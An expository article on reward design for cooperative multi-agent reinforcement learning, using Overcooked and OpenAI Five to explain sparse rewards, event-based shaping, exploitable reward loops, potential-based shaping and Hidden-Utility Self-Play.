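# Reward design for cooperative agents: event-based rewards, variational inverse control and language models

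## Cooperative tasks and the reward signal

Reward design is the part of reinforcement learning in which someone decides what earns a learning agent points, and how many. Reinforcement learning itself is a branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error. At each time step the agent observes the *state* of its surroundings and picks an *action*; it then receives a number, the *reward*, and the surroundings move to a new state. The agent's *policy* is the rule by which it chooses its action from what it observes (nowadays usually a neural network). Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected *discounted return*,

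$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, 20 points that lie thirty steps ahead count as about 14.8. The designer's intentions enter this calculation only through $r_t$. If the points go to the wrong behaviour, a better learning algorithm will only find that behaviour faster.

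In a cooperative task two or more agents act at once in the same surroundings, and all of them receive the same reward. Game theorists call this a common-payoff game, the term that Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, also use. For two players A and B the objective becomes

$$J(\pi_A, \pi_B) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t^{A}, a_t^{B})\Big],$$

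as Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, write it (with a human in the place of B). Here $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ are the two policies, and $R$ depends on the state and on what both players do in it. The *task reward* is the reward for the outcome that people actually want, shared by the whole team. Its plain sum over an episode, one run of the task from start to time limit, is the *task return*. Rewards are compared by the task return they lead to, because any other points that a designer hands out in training are only a means to it.

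### Overcooked

Much of the research on such teams uses one small cooking game. Carroll, Shah and colleagues built it as a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked* (*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, 2019). Two cooks in a grid kitchen must together put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps while the soup cooks, take it out with a dish and carry it to the serving area. Both players receive 20 points when a soup is served. Each cook has six actions: move in one of four directions, stand still, or "interact", whose effect depends on the tile in front of the cook (take an onion from the dispenser, drop it in the pot, leave it on a counter). If both cooks head for the same cell, neither moves (*On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*, 2024). Carroll and colleagues scored episodes of 400 steps, so a task return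 of 200 means ten soups.

The layout of the kitchen determines what kind of cooperation the pair needs. Cramped Room is a small shared space where the cooks easily collide, so the difficulty is mostly in moving around. In Coordination Ring, they travel between two opposite corners of a loop and must avoid blocking each other, which is easy if both go around in the same direction. Forced Coordination separates the cooks so that they cannot collide, but neither can serve a dish alone, and they have to pass items across a counter for every soup. In Counter Circuit, the efficient plan, which is not obvious, is to pass onions over the middle counter to the pot instead of carrying them around it. The original set has a fifth kitchen, Asymmetric Advantages, where each cook is better placed for a different part of the job.

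Yu and colleagues added Distant Tomato, which has two recipes, three onions or three tomatoes, each worth 20 points. Tomato soup cooks in 10 steps instead of 20, but the tomatoes are so far away that onion soup is still the better plan. A mixed soup earns nothing. The pair therefore has to settle on a recipe as it plays, and an agent that has only learnt to make onion soup can ruin a partner's tomato soup by adding onions.

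### Why a reward for success alone teaches slowly

One soup takes at least nine "interact" actions at the right tiles, plus walking and waiting: three to pick up onions, three to put them in the pot, and one each for the dish, the soup and the delivery. An untrained agent acts more or less at random, and the first eight of these actions earn it zero, the same as walking into a wall, so the reward gives it no sign of progress. Researchers call a reward like this *sparse*. Huang (2020) points out in *Action Guidance* that an agent in a strategy game sometimes finishes training without ever receiving a reward.

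The software for an Overcooked experiment in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (2026) at first accidentally discarded every reward except the 20 points for a soup. With only that reward, PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a standard training algorithm) could not learn Forced Coordination within a million steps, so the researchers restored the other rewards. A million steps is a short run of only 2,500 episodes of 400 steps, whereas Yu and colleagues train their final agents for 100 million steps. The failure is therefore evidence that learning from success alone is slow, but a longer run might have succeeded.

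The usual remedy is a *shaping reward*, an extra reward for intermediate steps on top of the task reward. Carroll and colleagues rewarded their agents for placing an onion in a pot, picking up a dish while a soup was cooking and taking the soup out, and reduced these rewards linearly to zero over training. *CooT* (2025) explains that shaping rewards are phased out because they are unavailable at deployment, and an agent that still depended on them could do much worse.

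Letting the agent learn its own shaping reward does not necessarily solve the problem. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) observes that techniques that do this purely from the agent's own experience have nothing to learn from until the agent earns a nonzero task reward, which is hard to achieve. The method it proposes therefore adds exploration bonuses.

Training more than one agent also raises the problem of *credit assignment*, which is working out which agent and which action deserves credit for a joint outcome. Suppose one cook fetches three onions, plates the soup and serves it, while the other paces in a corner. Both receive 20 points, so training strengthens the pacing along with the cooking. A team reward still provides a gradient for each agent, meaning a direction in which to adjust its policy. An agent whose actions make deliveries more likely will, over enough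 episodes, see more reward after those actions than after others. Su, Sun and Yu (2026) therefore seem to overstate the problem in *The End of Reward Engineering* when they write that a team reward "provides no gradient for individual improvement". However, the partner's behaviour makes the gradient noisy, and the noise gets worse as the team grows. Two cooks with six actions each have 36 joint actions per step; ten cooks would have about 60 million.

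The partner is also learning, which changes the problem itself. If B's policy stays fixed, A can treat B as part of the kitchen. The chance that A's action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ is then

$$P'(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_{b} P(s' \mid s, a, b)\, \pi_B(b \mid s),$$

an average over B's possible actions $b$, weighted by how often B takes them. Yu and colleagues use this step in a proof, and it reduces the two-player game to an ordinary problem for one agent. But $\pi_B$ appears on the right-hand side. Each time training updates B, the probabilities that A has been learning about shift as well. In Counter Circuit, leaving an onion on the middle counter is worthwhile only if the other cook picks it up. Early in training the other cook mostly doesn't, so the habit earns nothing and may well die out before the partner has learnt its half of the exchange.

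In a position paper without experiments, Su, Sun and Yu warn that such shifts can cause a reward that once produced cooperation to induce defection. This can happen when a designer rewards the agents separately for intermediate steps. Under a fully shared reward, defection is not a concern because neither agent can gain at the other's expense; the usual result is failed coordination.

### Self-play and unfamiliar partners

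Researchers mostly train these teams by *self-play*, in which an agent plays with copies of itself or with agents trained alongside it. Self-play needs no human data, and it has produced programs that beat human experts in competitive games such as Go. Carroll and colleagues use a toy example to show why this success does not automatically carry over to cooperation. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an opponent's mistake can only help the agent. In their cooperative example, both players receive the same payoff, and the agent goes left because it expects its partner to choose the move that earns them 8 points each. When the partner errs, both get 1 point, the worst outcome in the game.

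*Zero-shot coordination* means cooperating well with a partner never met in training, without further learning. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, credit the formal statement of the problem to Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. An easy test is *cross-play*, in which agents trained separately with the same method are paired with one another. Gessler and colleagues did this with ten PPO agents on each of the five original layouts. They trained a second set of ten in self-play from unusual starting positions, which they collected by letting the different agents play together. The average scores per episode were as follows.

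| Layout | Self-play | Cross-play | Self-play, varied starts | Cross-play, varied starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In two kitchens, it makes no difference who the partner is. In Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, teams lose more than half their score with an unfamiliar partner. Gessler and colleagues attribute most of the loss to agents meeting situations they had never seen, and less to incompatible conventions, because the varied starts recover so much of it. The figures for Forced Coordination support this explanation almost completely. Coordination Ring is less clear, because a gap of 71 points remains. Either way, a good cross-play score in these kitchens is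 weak evidence that an agent can adapt to a partner, and the same group built harder kitchens to test that ability.

Playing with people is a more demanding test. Carroll and colleagues had 60 participants each play all five layouts with one type of agent. Agents trained with a model of human play did better than self-play agents in three layouts and about as well in the other two. In Coordination Ring, the self-play agents tended to act as if traffic moved in only one direction, and they kept colliding with the human player until the human gave way.

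One way to prepare an agent for unfamiliar partners is to vary the partners it trains with. Strouse and colleagues trained 32 partners in separate self-play runs, kept early, half-trained and finished versions of each, and trained a new agent to play well with all of them. Paired with a model of human play, the new agent and its partner delivered an average of 10.6 soups per episode, compared with 4.7 when the researchers left the earlier versions out of the pool. Including those versions had a large effect without any change to the reward.

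### What a designed reward is for

Every partner in that pool had still learnt under the same task reward. Yu and colleagues object that people often don't try to maximise that reward, since someone may prefer to cook with tomatoes, for example. In Distant Tomato, all the partners they trained with the method of Strouse and colleagues ended up making only onion soup, so the final agent never trained with a partner that made anything else. They therefore trained some partners on other, hidden rewards that give them particular habits.

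A designed reward can thus serve two purposes, which are easy to confuse because both may use the same events in the kitchen. A shaping reward helps a team learn its task, and it succeeds if the task return goes up. A reward meant to produce a partner with a habit may deliberately make that partner worse at the task. It is judged by how well another agent copes after training with such partners. Yu and colleagues use shaping only for the agents that are supposed to play well, not for the partners with habits.

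For either purpose, the designer has to decide what to detect, how large the reward is and who receives it. Detection takes care. Carroll and colleagues, for example, reward picking up a dish only while a soup is cooking, so the program has to check the pot as well as the cook's hands. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) gives 3 points for putting an ingredient in the pot and 20 for delivering a soup. Practice differs most in who receives the reward. In the cooking game of *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026), the agents split the delivery reward equally, but a shaping reward goes only to the agent whose action caused the event. The version of Overcooked in *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) gives both kinds of reward to both agents jointly. Rewarding only the agent responsible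 makes credit assignment easier, but it can make two cooks compete to place the same onion. Automatic methods take over different parts of this work. A search over weights sets only the amounts, a model trained on examples of success replaces a hand-written detector, and a language model that writes reward code may set all three.

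## Building a reward from events, and how agents exploit it

An *event* is a condition on the state and the agents' actions that either occurs or does not at a given step, such as a cook putting an onion in a pot. An *event-based reward* adds a fixed number of points for each listed event that occurs. When a designer uses one for shaping, agent $i$ receives at step $t$

$$r_t^{i} = R(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t) + \lambda_t \sum_{k=1}^{m} w_k\, \phi_k^{i}(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t).$$

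Here $R$ is the task reward and $\mathbf{a}_t$ is the actions of both cooks. Each $\phi_k^{i}$ is a *detector*, a piece of code that returns 1 if event $k$ occurs and counts towards agent $i$'s reward, and 0 otherwise. The weight $w_k$ is the number of points for event $k$, which is negative for a penalty. The designer can use the factor $\lambda_t$ to fade out the extra points during training. The *event list* is the set of $m$ events that the designer chose to detect.

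Yu and colleagues write the sum as $\phi^\top w$ and limit the size of each weight. In a weighted sum, the points for one event can't depend on whether another has happened. For example, a dish is useful only when there is soup to put on it, but no choice of weights can express that, so the condition has to go into the detector.

### What one soup earns

In JaxMARL, a software library for training teams of agents quickly, the game Overcooked has only three shaping events besides the delivery. *GARDEN* (Urgun, 2026) gives the values of the shaping events and calls such built-in, hand-written shaping *native shaping*.

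| Step | Points | Times per soup | Total | Who receives them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an ingredient in a pot | 3 | 3 | 9 | The cook who acts |
| Pick up a dish when one is needed | 3 | 1 | 3 | The cook who acts |
| Pick up a cooked soup | 5 | 1 | 5 | The cook who acts |
| Deliver the soup | 20 | 1 | 20 | Both cooks |

A three-onion soup is therefore worth 37 points, 17 from shaping and 20 from the task reward. Yu and colleagues use the same shaping rewards of 3, 3 and 5 in their onion-only kitchens.

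If one cook fills the pot and the other plates and serves the soup, they end up with 29 and 28 points. If one does everything while the other paces, they get 37 and 20, and the training algorithm can use the 17-point gap to identify which cook did the work. But the pacing cook still gets 20 points, and agents do learn to rely on a partner's work. Carroll and colleagues found that agents trained from the start with a competent model of a human player mostly let the model make the soups and never became good at the game. They avoided this by training in self-play first and introducing the human model gradually. The Forced Coordination layout didn't have this problem because neither cook can score alone there.

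Designers also differ in how they set $\lambda_t$. Carroll and colleagues reduce it linearly to 0 over the first 2.5 million steps of self-play (3.5 million in Coordination Ring). Halfway through, shaping gives 1.5 points for an onion in the pot and 8.5 for a whole soup. Yu and colleagues spread the decline over all 100 million steps of their final training, except in Distant Tomato, where $\lambda_t$ stops at one half. Urgun keeps the shaping at full strength throughout, so the agent is never trained on the task reward alone, and 17 of the 37 points per soup always come from the designer's list.

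### Points from a loop

The following example is an illustration, not the result of an experiment. Suppose that the designer gives 3 points whenever a cook picks up a dish, with no further condition. A cook stands in front of a counter with a dish on it and chooses "interact" at every step. The first interaction picks the dish up and the second puts it back, so the cook earns 3 points every two steps. Over an episode of 400 steps that makes

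$$\frac{400}{2} \times 3 = 600$$

points. A pair that delivers ten soups in the same time earns $10 \times 37 = 370$, even if we count the shaping points of both cooks together. The loop has a task return of zero and a better score.

Discounting favors the loop even more, because its rewards start at the first step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the loop is worth about 148 points at the start of the episode. Ten soups delivered at intervals of 40 steps are worth about 73, if all 37 points for each arrive with the delivery. The loop is also much easier to discover than soup delivery, because taking the same action twice completes it.

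Fading out the shaping reward helps less than one might expect. When it is scaled by a factor $\lambda$, the loop earns $600\lambda$ and the ten soups earn $200 + 170\lambda$, so the soups earn more once $\lambda$ falls below about 0.47. On a schedule of 2.5 million steps, that happens after roughly 1.34 million. But an agent that has spent those steps lifting a dish has not learnt to make soup. As the shaping reward shrinks, the agent has to learn from the sparse reward alone, which the shaping was supposed to prevent, with less than half of the training left.

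Agents have found loops like this in practice. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) describes soccer robots that were rewarded for touching the ball, because possession matters in soccer. The robots learned to stay beside the ball and touch it as often as they could. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle and rewarded it for progress towards a goal. It learned to ride in circles, because it earned reward on the part of each lap that approached the goal and lost nothing on the part that led away.

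Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, warn that badly specified shaping can teach agents to hoard resources or to favour one subtask at the expense of the whole task, which in Overcooked leads to blocked corridors and poorly coordinated cooks. They use this to motivate their method and do not measure how often it happens. It is plausible, though, whenever only the cook who acts gets the points. A cook who earns 3 points for each onion has a reason to stand at the pot with a fourth onion while its partner tries to get past with a dish.

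### Guard conditions

The usual protection is a *guard condition*, an extra requirement in a detector that limits an event to situations where it helps. Yu and colleagues' event list for Overcooked has several good examples. A "useful dish pickup" occurs only if no dish is lying on a counter and the players hold fewer dishes than there are soups cooking or ready. The first requirement ends the loop above, because the cook's own dish is on the counter each time the cook reaches for it. The second stops two cooks from each fetching a dish for the same soup.

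Restricting where the dish comes from also gives some protection. Yu and colleagues' tables of shaping values give the 3 points for taking a dish from the *dispenser*. A cook could still collect dishes for the points, but would have to put each one on an empty counter. In a small kitchen, the exploit would earn a few dozen points at most before the counters filled up.

With more than one recipe, dropping an ingredient in a pot can be good or bad. The list therefore distinguishes placements by the most valuable soup that the pot can still become:

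- A *valid* placement leaves some order with a positive reward within reach.
- An *optimal* placement does not lower the value of the best soup still possible.
- A *catastrophic* placement lowers that value from something positive to zero.
- A *useless* placement goes into a pot whose value was already zero.

In Distant Tomato, where a mixed soup earns nothing, adding a third tomato to a pot of two is optimal, and adding an onion instead is catastrophic. Adding anything to a pot that holds one tomato and one onion is useless. A plain reward of 3 for any ingredient would be the same in all three cases, so an agent could collect 9 points per pot by making worthless soup. Valid and optimal differ only when recipes are worth different amounts. For example, adding an onion would be valid but not optimal if it turned a 20-point tomato soup into a 10-point mixed soup.

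Guards are easy to get slightly wrong. As Yu and colleagues word the definition, a useless placement also counts as optimal, because a value of zero cannot fall. This makes no difference in an onion-only kitchen, where no pot can be ruined, but in Distant Tomato an agent may still earn points for dropping a tomato into a ruined pot.

The shaping values for that kitchen show how hard it is to see the combined effect of a list of rewards. Yu and colleagues give 10 points for a "useful tomato pickup" (the partner holds no tomato, and some pot is partly full of nothing but tomatoes), 5 for an optimal tomato placement, and −15 for putting a tomato in an empty pot. The penalty seems intended to stop the agent from starting a tomato soup, while the bonuses encourage it to help with one that its partner has begun. The agent gets $5 - 15 = -10$ for the first tomato and $10 + 5 = 15$ each for the second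 and third. An agent that fills the pot with tomatoes by itself therefore gains 20 points, while onions earn nothing under these values until someone picks up a dish. So at full strength the values favour tomato soup, the recipe that takes longer, despite the penalty.

Most of the agents trained with these values ignored the tomato bonus. Yu and colleagues report that agents from the three other methods they tested never chose to place a tomato. The bonus was probably too small to justify the long walk, and a partner who cooks only onions would have spoiled the soup anyway. The reward worked tolerably well because of the kitchen it was used in, and the same values could produce different behaviour if the tomatoes were closer.

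Ideal guards would make each delivered soup bring exactly 17 points of shaping reward and let nothing else bring any. Then $n$ soups would earn $37n$ instead of $20n$, and the ranking of policies would stay the same. No list of guards achieves this perfectly. If a pot is full when time runs out, for example, the agents have earned 9 points for a soup they never delivered. The designer must also think of each loophole in advance or wait for an agent to find it.

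### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell looked for a form of shaping that rules out such loops altogether. Their answer begins with a *potential* $\Phi(s)$, a score that the designer assigns to every state, and rewards only the change in it:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\, \Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

An agent that moves to a better state gains points, and an agent that moves back loses them. Take a loop of two steps, from $s$ to $s'$ and back to $s$. The second step counts for less by the factor $\gamma$, so the total is

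$$
\begin{aligned}
F(s,s') + \gamma F(s',s) &= \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s) - \Phi(s')\big) \\
&= (\gamma^2 - 1)\,\Phi(s).
\end{aligned}
$$

Since $\gamma$ is below 1, the factor $\gamma^2 - 1$ is negative, so the agent cannot gain reward from the loop as long as $\Phi$ is never negative. Suppose a dish has a potential of 3 in the cook's hand and 0 on the counter. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the cook earns 2.97 points by picking it up. The cook then loses 3 points by putting it down, or 2.97 after discounting, for a net gain of zero.

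The same cancellation works over a whole episode. Each intermediate potential appears twice, once with a plus sign when the agent arrives in the state and once with a minus sign when it leaves, so that only the ends remain:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The term $\Phi(s_0)$ depends only on where the agent starts. The other term is zero if the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero, and it shrinks to zero in an endless task. (In an episode of 400 steps with $\gamma = 0.99$, even a leftover potential of 17 adds only 0.3 points.) The shaping therefore adds the same amount to the return of every policy, so the best policy remains the best. This holds for negative potentials too. A loop may then earn a small shaping reward each time around, but every other behaviour earns just as much over the long run.

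Suppose we turn the Overcooked values into a potential, so that a state scores 3 for each onion in the pot, 3 more once a cook holds the dish for the soup, and 5 more once the soup is on the dish. As the pair works, the potential climbs to 9, then 12, then 17, and the cooks collect about the same points as before. Delivering the soup returns the kitchen to its starting state, so the potential drops to 0 and the shaping takes away 17 points. This leaves a net reward of $20 - 17 = 3$ for the delivery step. Over the whole soup, the pair earns roughly the 20 points of the task reward, most of it before the delivery, whereas ordinary event bonuses would add to those 20 points.

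Most event bonuses therefore fall outside the guarantee. When both cooks in Overcooked stand still and no soup is cooking, the state does not change (ignoring the clock), and an ordinary event list gives no reward. Potential-based shaping would give $\gamma\Phi(s) - \Phi(s) = (\gamma - 1)\Phi(s)$, which is zero only if $\Phi(s) = 0$. The potential would thus have to be zero in every such state, whether the dish is on the counter or in the cook's hand. Picking up the dish would then also give zero reward instead of the event bonus of 3.

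A reward can still be good if it falls outside the guarantee. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that the potential-based form is necessary, but only in the sense that any other added reward *may* lead to a worse policy unless the designer knows more about the task. A designer with well-guarded events does know more. Without the guarantee, though, the safety of the event list depends on the details of the kitchen, which someone has to check again when the kitchen changes.

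### When several agents learn

The proof for one agent assumes a fixed environment, and a partner who is learning violates that assumption. Devlin and Kudenko (2011) pointed out in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* that researchers had been using potential-based shaping for teams without asking whether the guarantee still held. They showed that a weaker guarantee holds, in which shaping leaves the game's *Nash equilibria* unchanged. These are the combinations of policies in which no agent can do better by changing its own policy alone.

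This follows from the formula above. When the partner's policy is fixed, the other agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem. Shaping adds the same constant to the return of every policy that agent could choose, so its best reply to that partner stays the same. If this holds for every agent, shaping doesn't change which combinations of policies are equilibria, because an equilibrium is a combination in which every agent plays a best reply.

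A game can have many equilibria, though, and shaping can change which one the team reaches. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two cooks in Distant Tomato earn 200 points an episode if both make onion soup, 140 if both make tomato soup, and 0 if they disagree. Both agreements are equilibria, because a cook who switches alone lowers the score to 0. Now add a potential that is higher when there are tomatoes in the pot. The pair's first rewards come from adding tomatoes, so it practises tomato soup and may settle on it permanently, earning 140. This does not contradict any theorem, because onion soup is still the best joint plan, but neither cook can switch to it successfully alone. A potential that favours onions could equally lead a pair to 200 when it would otherwise have settled at 140.

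Devlin and Kudenko also discuss an older result, that for a single agent with a *Q-table*, a list of the return it expects from each action in each state, potential-based shaping has the same effect as starting the table with different values. This explains the behaviour of teams rather well, because the starting values don't change the game but do determine what the agents try first, and each agent then adapts to what the others have been trying. *An Empirical Study of Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Advice* likewise describes shaping as affecting only the exploration of the agent that receives it. The study uses RoboCup KeepAway, a simulated soccer exercise in which one team tries to keep the ball from another. Its three shaping schemes encourage habits such as keeping a minimum distance from teammates and taking on particular roles.

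The choice of potential therefore matters more in a team than for a single agent. A poor potential slows learning in both cases, but in a team it can also determine how good the final result is. *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) lists better final performance among the benefits that a good potential can bring to a team. The paper also notes that earlier proofs assume a potential that never changes. Fading the shaping out during training breaks that assumption, although Urgun and Gungor note that later work extended the theory to potentials that vary over time.

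The designer still has to work out what $\Phi$ should be. Ng and his co-authors give methods for building it from the distance to a goal or from subgoals reached, but these are better suited to a robot crossing a room than to two cooks sharing a kitchen. In Counter Circuit, for example, the value of an onion on the middle counter depends on whether the partner will pick it up. The ideal potential would be the return that a good team could still earn from each state, but a designer who knew that would have little need to train the agents. To write a potential, the designer must judge every state in the game, rather than the dozen or so moments in an event list.

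In *Plan-based reward shaping for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Devlin and Kudenko say the remaining question is how to choose a useful potential. They generate one from a plan, using STRIPS, a formal language that describes each action by what it requires and what it changes. Someone still has to write those descriptions by hand. Fifteen years after the result for teams, Urgun and Gungor still list designing the potential by hand as an unsolved practical problem.

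### OpenAI Five's reward table

The largest well-documented event-based reward for a team was used to train OpenAI Five, a system that learned the computer game Dota 2 in 2018 and 2019. Two teams of five heroes each defend a base, and the game ends when one team destroys the other's main building. A game lasts about 45 minutes, or roughly 20,000 steps for the agent, so a reward for winning alone would be extremely sparse. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) lists all 21 rewarded results, including the following.

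| Result | Points | Who receives them |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | Every hero on the team |
| Losing the courier, which carries items | −2 | Every hero on the team |
| Dying | −1 | The hero |
| Gaining gold, per unit | 0.006 | The hero |
| Gaining experience, per unit | 0.002 | The hero |
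| Recovering from no health to full health | 2 | The hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero |
| Each second in the wrong part of the map | −0.15 | The hero |

The agent loses 0.6 points for killing an enemy, even though kills are desirable. A kill also yields a lot of gold and experience, which the list rewards separately, so the penalty corrects for counting the same success twice. All rewards except the one for winning or losing are multiplied by $0.6^{T/10}$ after $T$ minutes, so they shrink as the game goes on. A barracks is initially worth more than a win, but after half an hour it is worth about 1.3 points, while a win is still worth 5. Berner and colleagues introduced the factor because heroes become so powerful late in the game that the rewards from that phase would otherwise far outweigh all earlier ones.

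They modelled the list loosely on potential-based shaping but say that its guarantees do not apply. Health behaves much like a potential, because a hero gains points when it recovers and loses them when it is hurt. The score rises faster at low health, so a hero loses about 0.56 points with the first half of its health and about 1.44 with the second. Gold is an ordinary bonus, because the hero keeps the points after it has spent or lost the money.

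The list also raised the question of who should receive the points, this time with five players. If only the hero who acts gets them, it learns quickly but has little reason to help the others. If all five share, four of them receive points for something they didn't do, which adds noise. Berner and colleagues made the choice adjustable with a parameter that they called *team spirit*, $\tau$. If hero $i$ has earned $\rho_i$ points and the team average is $\bar\rho$, the hero receives

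$$r_i = (1 - \tau)\,\rho_i + \tau\,\bar\rho.$$

Suppose one hero earns a point and the other four earn nothing, so the average is 0.2. At $\tau = 0$, the first hero keeps the whole point. At $\tau = 0.3$, it gets 0.76 and each teammate gets 0.06, and at $\tau = 1$ all five get 0.2. The designers eventually wanted $\tau = 1$, since only the team's success mattered. But they found that a low value gave each hero a clearer signal while it was still learning to fight, so they started at 0.3 and gradually raised it to 0.8 in one of their two long training runs and to 1 in the other. Like the fading of shaping rewards in Overcooked, this gives the agents an easier goal at first and brings them closer to the real one later.

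In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions 2–0, and then won 99.4% of more than 7,000 public games. The project's members wrote the reward once, at the beginning, from their own knowledge of Dota 2, and changed it only slightly afterwards. This shows that rewarding a long list of events can work very well even without a guarantee. It is harder to tell how much of the success is due to the list, because the project also trained for ten months on an enormous scale, and Berner and colleagues did not test the individual weights.

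They tried a small run with no reward except for winning or losing. To their surprise, the agent learned to beat a hand-written program consistently. It reached 155 on their skill scale, where random play is 0, the hand-written program is about 100 and the version that beat the champions is 254. It needed far more experience than an agent in a comparable run with the full list of event rewards. The two runs also differed in how far ahead the agent looked, an hour against three minutes, so the comparison does not completely isolate the effect of the list. The agent trained without the list played the opening poorly, but had learned to coordinate its fights towards the end of the game, when the reward for winning was close.

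## Varying the weights on a fixed list of events

Once a designer has fixed the event list, a program can search for the weights. *Human-Level Performance in 3D Multiplayer Games with Population-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019) did this with teams of agents playing Capture the Flag in a first-person computer game. Each agent in a population had its own weights for game events such as picking up the flag. Agents with fewer wins copied the settings of stronger ones, with small random changes, so the weights evolved while the agents were learning to play. Winning determined which weights survived, so the search selected for shaping rewards that helped agents win.

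Later work on Overcooked mostly varies the weights to produce partners with different habits.

### Hidden-Utility Self-Play

Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP), introduced by Yu and colleagues, starts by drawing a random weight for each event from a small set of values. In the onion-only kitchens, the weight is −10, 0 or 10 for taking an onion from the dispenser, for putting one in the pot and for picking up a soup. It is 0 or 10 for taking a dish, and −10 or 0 for a delivery. The task reward is either included in full or left out. This makes $3 \times 3 \times 3 \times 2 \times 2 \times 2 = 216$ possible reward functions. A draw of 10 for putting onions in the pot and 0 for everything else should produce an agent that fills pots and leaves the serving to its partner.

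For each draw, two agents learn together. One receives only the hidden reward, the weighted sum $\phi^\top w$. The other receives the task reward and can't see its partner's weights. The goal of training is a Nash equilibrium between the two. The method keeps the agent with the hidden reward and discards the other.

Many draws lead to the same behaviour, so HSP filters the results. It measures how much a set $S$ of partners varies by

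$$\mathrm{ED}(S) = \sum_{i,j \in S} \sum_k c_k \left| n_k^{(i)} - n_k^{(j)} \right|,$$

where $n_k^{(i)}$ is the average number of times event $k$ occurs in an episode with partner $i$, and $c_k$ is 1 divided by the highest such count. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three partners put 30, 28 and 6 onions in pots and deliver 0, 0 and 10 soups. The first two differ by $2/30 \approx 0.07$, and the first and third by $24/30 + 10/10 = 1.8$. The filter starts from a random partner and keeps adding the one that raises the total most, so it would pair the third cook with one of the others before it took both of the near-duplicates.

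Yu and colleagues trained 36 partners with hidden rewards in this way and kept 18. They added 18 ordinary partners by taking early, half-trained and finished versions of six agents trained on the task reward plus a bonus for differing from one another. The final agent trains with this combined pool of 36 on the task reward plus the shaping described earlier. Its network has a memory, so it can infer what a partner is trying to do from that partner's recent moves.

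Yu and colleagues support the method with a proof that some hidden reward exists for every fixed way of playing. The idea is easy to see if training also rewards *entropy*, a measure of how random the agent's choices are, with a factor $\alpha$. To reproduce a cook with policy $\pi$, set the hidden reward to $\alpha \log \pi(a \mid s)$. An agent that plays $\pi'$ instead then expects, in each state,

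$$\sum_a \pi'(a \mid s)\, \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) + \alpha \mathcal{H}(\pi') = -\alpha\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi).$$

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $\pi'$ is from $\pi$ and is zero only if they are the same. The agent therefore does best by copying the cook exactly.

However, this reward needs a separate number for every action in every state, whereas HSP draws six numbers in the onion-only kitchens. The proof shows that hidden rewards in general can describe any cook whose choices depend only on the current state, but it does not show that weights on a short event list can. Experiments have to test whether those weights cover enough of what people do.

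### How well the final agent adapts

Yu and colleagues compared HSP with three methods whose partners all learn under the task reward: fictitious co-play (the method of Strouse and colleagues described earlier) and two variants that encourage the partners to differ. All four methods used a pool of 36 partners, and the tests with programmed partners used five random seeds. The paper's text gives 100 million training steps per policy, but its list of settings gives 10 million for the partners and 100 million only for the final agent.

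The table shows scores per episode, averaged over both starting positions. The learned human models are networks that imitate recorded human play, and the scripts are hand-written programs, each of which strongly favors one behavior. Many Orders is a kitchen with three pots and three recipes.

| Partner and kitchen | Fictitious co-play | Maximum entropy | Trajectory diversity | HSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
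| Human model, Asymmetric Advantages | 243 | 248 | 242 | 259 |
| Human model, Coordination Ring | 161 | 163 | 146 | 160 |
| Human model, Counter Circuit | 94 | 110 | 57 | 107 |
| Script that puts dishes on counters, Counter Circuit | 57 | 53 | 57 | 79 |
| Script that puts tomatoes in pots, Distant Tomato | 16 | 20 | 23 | 278 |
| People, Counter Circuit | 123 | 136 | 109 | 157 |
| People, Distant Tomato | 336 | 328 | 322 | 319 |
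| People, Many Orders | 317 | 321 | 324 | 383 |

With the tomato script, HSP scored 277.9 and the other methods scored between 15.6 and 23.3, or about fourteen soups compared with one. The script never serves, so the other cook has to notice the tomatoes, keep onions out of that pot and deliver the soup. But this test also suits HSP best, because its weights for Distant Tomato can be up to 20 for taking a tomato and 10 for putting one in a pot. Yu and colleagues found that the scripts differ from every partner in the pool by their event counts, but the scripts are still habits that the event list describes well.

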